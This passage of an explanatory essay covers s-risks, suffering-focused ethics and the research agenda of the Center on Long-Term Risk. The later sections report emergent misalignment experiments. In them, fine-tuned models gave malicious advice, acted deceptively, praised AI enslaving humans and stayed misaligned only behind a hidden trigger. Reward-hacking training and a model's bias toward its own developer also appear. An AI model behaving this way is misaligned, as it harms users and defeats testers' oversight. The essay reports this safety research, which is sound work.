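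Another disagreement concerns Brauner and Grosse-Holz's suggestion that humanity might one day discover suffering elsewhere in the universe and relieve it. They put the chance of such a discovery at 20 percent, and assume that altruists would then spend a quarter of their resources on relief. They also guess that future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on directly opposed ones. Out of every 100 units spent on either kind of aim, about 2.5 would then go to creating suffering and an expected 4.9 to relieving it. They call the figure for relief an upper bound, since there might be too little suffering to use up those resources.

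DiGiovanni accepts the other assumptions for the sake of argument, but thinks the ratio can be justified only up to 10, partly because people who want to spread life may cause suffering while trying to do good. At that ratio, about 9 units would go to creating suffering and 4.5 to relieving it. The two amounts would be equal at a ratio of about 20. Since both figures are guesses, the calculation mainly shows that the answer can easily change.

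Humans might someday end the suffering of wild animals, which would be a strong reason to want humanity to survive. But DiGiovanni points out that humans might also take wildlife to other planets or simulate it. A one-in-a-million chance of doing this on the scale of a million Earths adds, in expectation, one Earth's worth of wildlife. That would be enough to cancel the benefit of relieving all wild-animal suffering on Earth for an equal length of time. The arithmetic is valid, but the argument relies on a tiny probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

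DiGiovanni warns against trying to cause extinction. He argues that it would discredit the cause of reducing suffering and violate other people's values, and that it might lead to catastrophes that left survivors in a worse world. He concludes that longtermists should put more effort into improving the future and less into preventing extinction.

Gloor is more optimistic than DiGiovanni about what a symmetrical view implies. In 2023, a reader cited DiGiovanni's work as evidence that the future might be negative on any plausible moral view. In response, Gloor considered what the wisest people in effective altruism would conclude after studying the question for a year. He put the chance below 10 percent that they would find the future negative in expectation if happiness and suffering counted equally or nearly so. He added that he didn't expect the median future to be great, and that this symmetrical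 view was at the far end of what he considered defensible. His estimate is one person's guess about what a group would conclude, but it fits what he and Althaus had written seven years earlier.

### Imposing risks on people who cannot consent

The arguments so far add up good and bad outcomes. Knutsson uses the ethics of risk, in which it also matters who bears a risk, who benefits from it and whether the people at risk agreed to it. He asks the reader to imagine driving an injured person to the hospital a little faster than is safe. This puts pedestrians in slightly more danger, but seems justified if it is likely to save the passenger from chronic pain. It would not be justified if its only purpose were to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls such an increase in pleasure a pure benefit, meaning one that does not reduce anything bad.

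Knutsson thinks settling space to create happy lives resembles the second drive. The victims of a bad future could not have consented to the risk. They would also be different people from those who would have flourished in a good future, since the two histories would produce different populations. Some people would therefore bear the risk for the sake of a pure benefit to others. Knutsson also sees no disaster in the absence of those happy lives, just as he sees none in a lifeless planet staying lifeless.

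Knutsson would treat extinction that kills people much like any other mass death. Ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because more people die, and he would not count the end of the species as an additional harm. He concludes that people should generally prevent extinction only by means that reduce, or at least do not increase, the risk of vast, severe suffering. Preventing great wars would qualify, as would some AI safety mechanisms.

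Knutsson's hospital example is hard to reconcile with so strict a rule. Saving billions of people from dying is not a pure benefit, so it resembles the drive in that example, which does seem to justify some added risk to others. The exchange rate was meant to answer questions such as how much risk is justified, and Knutsson does not offer a number. It is also unclear whether someone who prevents a pandemic thereby imposes a risk on people born centuries later. Knutsson notes that the morally relevant notion of imposing a risk is hard to define when omissions are involved, though he does not base his argument on this. Still, his approach explains why a person could object to some of these gambles even if the expected happiness far exceeded the expected suffering.

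### Why the essay recommends cooperation

Althaus and Gloor still do not oppose efforts to prevent extinction. They accept that other people's values are often legitimate, and they ask those who worry about s-risks to complement such efforts by "taking care of the things that could go wrong". They see people who work to prevent extinction and people who worry about s-risks as allies against indifference to the long-term future and against the way events tend to go badly when everyone just follows their own incentives.

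There is also a practical reason for this. In Sittler's model, the value of the future depends on the chance of surviving, the number of beings who will live and the average value of their lives. Raising the first two helps only if those lives are good on balance, but both optimists and pessimists would count better lives as a gain. Suppose that 100 people worked to prevent extinction and ten equally effective people worked against them, canceling out the efforts of ten of the 100. If these twenty all switched to improving the quality of the future, the chance of survival would stay the same and both sides would gain. Sittler therefore recommends the same bargain over space colonization that Tomasik does.

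Althaus and Gloor also make a case to people who are unsure which moral view is right. They suggest picturing a "moral parliament" in which each view gets seats in proportion to how plausible one finds it. If a person gives 30 percent credence to suffering-focused views, delegates for those views would hold 30 percent of the seats. Though a minority, they could bargain for some of the person's time and money to go toward reducing s-risks.

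A parliament can give a very different answer from averaging exchange rates. Someone who is 90 percent confident that N is 1 and 10 percent confident that it is 10,000 has an average N of about 1,000. If H/S is 100, survival is bad by that average, even though the person is 90 percent confident in a view on which it is good. In a parliament, the delegates for the minority view have only a tenth of the votes, however strongly they feel. They would be unlikely to win a vote against survival, but would have a good chance of getting support for making terrible future suffering less likely.

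Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue from the other side but propose a similar division of labor. They want preventing extinction to remain a key part of what longtermists do, and they advise people with strongly suffering-focused views to look first at work that improves the future without making survival its main goal.

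## Whether the risks can be reduced, and the work that followed

Althaus and Gloor concede that if the future's rulers want both more happiness and less suffering, there will probably be more happiness to create than suffering to prevent. Some people see this as a reason to focus on survival, even if they give suffering somewhat more weight. Althaus and Gloor call the concern valid but reply that it leaves out how much difference extra effort can make and how few people already work on s-risks.

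### Whether the worst outcomes are easier to avoid

Althaus and Gloor write that creating vast happiness without vast suffering requires "hitting a bulls-eye in the space of all possible outcomes". If a good life needs freedom and friendship as well as pleasure, a future without one of them could be much less valuable. Avoiding a class of terrible outcomes may be easier because any future outside that class counts as success. At least as a first step, they therefore recommend "worst-case AI safety", which aims to make the worst failures less likely instead of relying on getting everything right.

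Daniel gave a toy example in his 2017 talk. Suppose engineers could ensure that any superintelligent AI shuts down after a thousand years. This would do little to prevent extinction, since the AI could kill everyone in its first year, but it would rule out suffering that lasts for millions of years.

The size of a target shows how hard it is to hit, but not how much an extra year of work improves the odds. Suppose a utopia would contain 100 units of happiness and an s-risk one unit of suffering. For someone with an exchange rate of 1, raising the chance of utopia by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth as much as lowering the chance of the s-risk by a full point, which would eliminate an s-risk that had only a 1 percent chance. With an exchange rate of 1,000, lowering the chance of the s-risk by a thousandth of a point would match the same gain in the chance of utopia. Althaus and Gloor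 don't estimate how far effort could shift either probability, and say only that avoiding the worst "could arguably be easier". Daniel was similarly modest, calling s-risks "at least minimally tractable".

By 2023 Gloor was more doubtful about how the research had begun. He wrote that he and others had chosen s-risks for their potential scale, not because they looked especially likely or preventable. To prevent one, someone must predict how AI will change the world and then what will happen in the changed world. This goes far beyond anything forecasting studies have tested, and Gloor thought there was only "the brittlest of reasons" to assume it might work.

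He proposed getting around the problem by shaping the goals of the next powerful AI systems. An agent keeps pursuing its goal as circumstances change, so this may influence distant events without anyone having to foresee them. Researchers could try to keep spiteful or sadistic tendencies out of these systems, for example, or design them so that a small error can't produce the worst outcomes. This requires much less forecasting, but it works only if these systems stay in control or pass their goals on to their successors.

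The proposal also changes who should do the work. People had joined the field because of their moral views, whereas shaping an AI's goals takes a detailed understanding of how developers train it. Gloor therefore appealed to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He granted that it might be too early for them to do anything useful about s-risks, but thought they would be the first to notice when that changed.

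### Near misses

Gloor thinks it is unclear whether ordinary alignment research reduces s-risks. An AI that shares human values would not aim for vast suffering, but progress in alignment also changes how AI systems fail. As researchers get better at alignment, a failed attempt is more likely to be a near miss, an AI whose goals differ slightly from the intended ones.

An AI whose only goal is to prove theorems may never create anything like a person, but one that has learned to value human lives might create trillions of them. If its idea of a good life is slightly wrong, the mistake would affect them all. Such an AI would also be a better target for extortion.

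Better alignment could make s-risks more likely for a while. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 10 percent of near misses lead to an s-risk, compared with 2 percent of failures that miss by a lot and 0.5 percent of successes.

| Stage of alignment research | Success | Near miss | Far off | Chance of an s-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 10% | 70% | 2.5% |
| Middle | 40% | 20% | 40% | 3.0% |
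| Late | 70% | 10% | 20% | 1.75% |

Between the early and middle stages, the chance of success doubles, but the chance of an s-risk also rises. The chance of an s-risk falls only once near misses become rarer again. If the gap between the 10 percent and the 2 percent were smaller, that chance would fall throughout, but nobody knows how large the gap is.

Gloor argues that AI companies would try to align their systems even if every altruistic researcher quit, so it is hard to tell what difference one more researcher makes. He expects that difference, whatever it is, to be smaller than the effect of work aimed directly at s-risks. He thinks longtermists could combine the two kinds of work so that together they make alignment more likely and s-risks less likely.

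Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) have taken such doubts further. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Sylvester Kollin, Jesse Clifton (CLR's executive director until January 2025) and colleagues consider altruists who have no idea whether an action's distant effects would be good or bad. They develop rules for setting such effects aside and judging the action by the rest, and argue that this favors helping those alive now or soon over longtermism. CLR still works on the long term, but part of its research is now about when it would be safe to intervene at all. In *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), CLR's managing director, Tristan Cook, warns that many intuitive ways of reducing s-risks could make things worse.

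### How neglected the problem is

In a footnote, Althaus and Gloor qualify their claim that no other organization focused on s-risks. They credit the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute with "significant effort" on the problem.

At least two groups now specialize in s-risks. The Center for Reducing Suffering studies moral views that give s-risks more weight and practical ways to reduce the risks, while CLR concentrates on AI. In its September 2022 profile of the problem, 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks. It recommends the work only "sometimes", partly because it knows of fewer good opportunities in this area than in its top priority areas.

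CLR is still small. A funding shortfall forced it to plan a significantly smaller budget for 2023 than for 2022, according to its *Transparency* page. In 2025 Clifton's successor as head of research, Mia Taylor, left after a few months, and staff departures led CLR to cut back its community-building. At the end of that year it was seeking $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget target, which included hiring up to three empirical researchers. By mid-2026 it had hired one person for its empirical team, and another member of the team had gone on a sabbatical that might become permanent, according to CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026). Eight people joined its summer research fellowship, up from four the year before.

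The claim of neglect still holds if one counts only people who say they work on s-risks. That count leaves out the far larger number of AI safety researchers whose work may also reduce s-risks. Althaus and Gloor inferred from the neglect that some easy ways to help must still be untried. But a problem may also stay neglected because people look into it and can't find anything useful to do, which is close to the reason 80,000 Hours gives for its lukewarm recommendation.

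### From indifference to malice

The ideas reached a wider audience through introductions such as Daniel's talk and Baumann's 2022 book *Avoiding the Worst*, both of which 80,000 Hours recommends. Daniel thought evil intent accounted for only "a tiny part" of the danger from s-risks. He was more worried about accidents, such as early digital minds that suffer but can't communicate it, and about conflicts in which nobody wants suffering for its own sake.

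Althaus has since moved toward the causes that Daniel played down. In 2020 he and Baumann published *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, which starts from the observation that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes. These traits tend to occur together, and psychologists call their common basis the "dark core" of personality. People with a strong dark core seem more likely than average to gain power in government and industry, according to *Risks from malevolent actors*, a topic page on the discussion site EA Forum.

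Althaus later came to think fanatics might be even more worrying than sadists. A sadist enjoys hurting others, while a fanatic may believe that hurting wrongdoers is morally right and count most of humanity among them. In February 2026 he and his co-authors developed this idea in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. They define fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. They judge it a major driver of eight of the ten atrocities since 1800 with the most intentional killings.

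They also surveyed 1,084 people about eternal punishment. They counted respondents who agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish the evil forever. These respondents also had to choose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and say that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves this. Between 11 and 14 percent met all three conditions in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Requiring consistent answers screens out some careless responses. Still, agreeing with a statement about hell has no consequences for respondents, and is weak evidence of what they would do if they had the power to create one.

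They argue for focusing on intent because technology gives people more control over events. Deaths from infection and starvation have fallen sharply since 1800, and a civilization with superintelligent AI could prevent nearly every accident. What happened would then depend mostly on what powerful agents wanted. The worst futures might come from an AI that faithfully obeys a fanatic, and alignment research alone would do nothing to prevent that. Althaus and his co-authors recommend preventing coups that use AI, controlling who gets advanced computer chips, and giving AI systems a wise and benevolent character of their own.

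Factory farming is a difficult case for this argument. Althaus and his co-authors call it arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time, but leave it out of their table of atrocities. It grew as people gained more control over nature, because the people in charge use that control to prevent only the harms they care enough about.

### Preventing conflict between AI systems

CLR works on how AI systems might deliberately create suffering, either to win a conflict or out of something like malice. For conflicts, it studies safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with.

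Suppose two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a disputed region before learning that the other has done the same. The demands are incompatible, so they go to war. If the war destroys 40 percent of the region and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each can expect 30 percent. If they had agreed to simulate the war and abide by the result, each could expect 50 percent without lowering its demand. The simulation would have to avoid creating minds that suffer.

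Another version protects against extortion. An AI that cares about suffering could give its successor an additional "surrogate" goal, such as preventing anyone from building a certain kind of useless statue, and make this goal matter to the successor slightly more than preventing suffering. An extortionist would then do best to threaten to build statues. The successor would concede exactly as much as before, but nobody would suffer if the extortionist carried out the threat.

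These arrangements could fail in several ways. A party that expects conflict to do less damage might demand more, so others will take part only if they can check that it hasn't. The parties might also prefer different arrangements and fail to agree on one. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, sets out conditions under which each party would want to join, but these conditions depend partly on AI systems being able to verify how their rivals would have acted in other circumstances.

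DiGiovanni expects that highly capable AI systems would probably adopt safe Pareto improvements anyway, so the work is useful mainly if an early mistake would rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni is testing whether current models recommend commitments that would have this effect, though he says it is unclear how well the results will apply to future systems. CLR says its "very limited capacity" is holding back this line of research.

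### Malicious personas and emergent misalignment

CLR's other agenda, the *Model Persona Research Agenda*, concerns the personalities of language models. It describes a persona as a bundle of traits that tend to occur together in a model's training text. Training that reinforces one trait may therefore bring out the others. CLR worries most about sadism, spite and a desire to punish, because an AI with such traits could produce an outcome much worse than an empty universe. CLR used to study these traits mainly as causes of conflict, but now also considers AI systems that might want to cause suffering for other reasons.

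Much of this research grew out of an experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues, including Niels Warncke, who now leads CLR's empirical work. They trained finished language models further (fine-tuned them) on a narrow set of examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning the flaws. The researchers then gave the models prompts unrelated to programming.

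The fine-tuned models often gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and wrote that AI should enslave humans. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, though every model behaved normally some of the time. Betley, Warncke and colleagues returned to the subject in *Nature* in 2026 and reported misaligned responses in as many as 50 percent of cases.

Betley and Tan's team ran further tests to find the cause. When they changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broad misalignment did not appear. Insecure code alone was not enough to cause it, and what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions seems to have mattered. The misaligned models also behaved differently from "jailbroken" ones, which accept harmful requests. In another test, the researchers trained models to write insecure code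 only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. These models were misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know about it would have missed the problem.

Later experiments produced the effect with much milder material. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on over a thousand examples of cheating at harmless tasks, such as exploiting flaws in how a poem was graded. After this training, GPT-4.1 wrote fantasies about becoming a dictator and encouraged users to poison their husbands. In another CLR study, GPT-4.1 was trained only on unpopular tastes in music and architecture, and it gave misaligned answers to the original study's questions 15.9 percent of the time.

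Researchers at AI companies also studied emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and Watkins of OpenAI identified a pattern of activity inside the models that they called a "toxic persona" and linked to the misaligned behavior. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found emergent misalignment under realistic training conditions. Standard safety training made their model behave well in ordinary chats, but the model was still misaligned when it carried out tasks as an agent.

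One remedy, which CLR helped develop, is inoculation prompting. During training, researchers add an instruction that asks for the bad behavior, and they remove it afterward. Because the instruction already explains the behavior, training is less likely to change the model's general character. In a simple demonstration, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Once the instruction was removed, the model wrote in capitals but answered in English. The remedy is incomplete, because prompts similar to the instruction can still bring the bad behavior back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment in this way, so that it appears only in certain contexts.

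Other work casts doubt on how general the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models, mostly at the largest sizes, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that small details of the training data can change the results. A difference in length between the good and bad answers largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

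Another problem for anyone interested in s-risks is that these experiments are usually scored by an overall rate of misalignment. That rate can't show whether a model has become malicious or merely careless, which is the distinction CLR cares about most. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 13 training datasets and tracked eight kinds of bad behavior separately. They found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently.

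These experiments weaken one of Daniel's assumptions. He thought it very unlikely that anyone would create an AI that wanted suffering for its own sake. Developers may not have to intend it, since language models can pick up malicious-sounding traits as a side effect of training for something else. But a model that praises dictators in half its answers and behaves normally in the rest has not shown a lasting desire to hurt anyone. To cause astronomical suffering, an AI would need enormous power, the ability to create minds that feel, and such a desire, which would have to survive further training. None of these experiments tested for that combination. CLR itself says it has no access to the future systems it is worried about, and that no particular path to catastrophe stands out as likely.

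Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025), in *A Case for Model Persona Research*, argue that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both existential risks and s-risks. This broad appeal helps explain why others joined in, but it also makes the research less specific to s-risks. For example, a 2026 paper with a CLR contributor found that Claude Opus 4.8 rated the AI bubble as less likely to pop when a user was considering investing in Anthropic, which made the model, than when the user was considering OpenAI. This bias is a real fault, but it has little to do with cruelty. In mid-2026 CLR announced that it would narrow its empirical work to malevolent personas.
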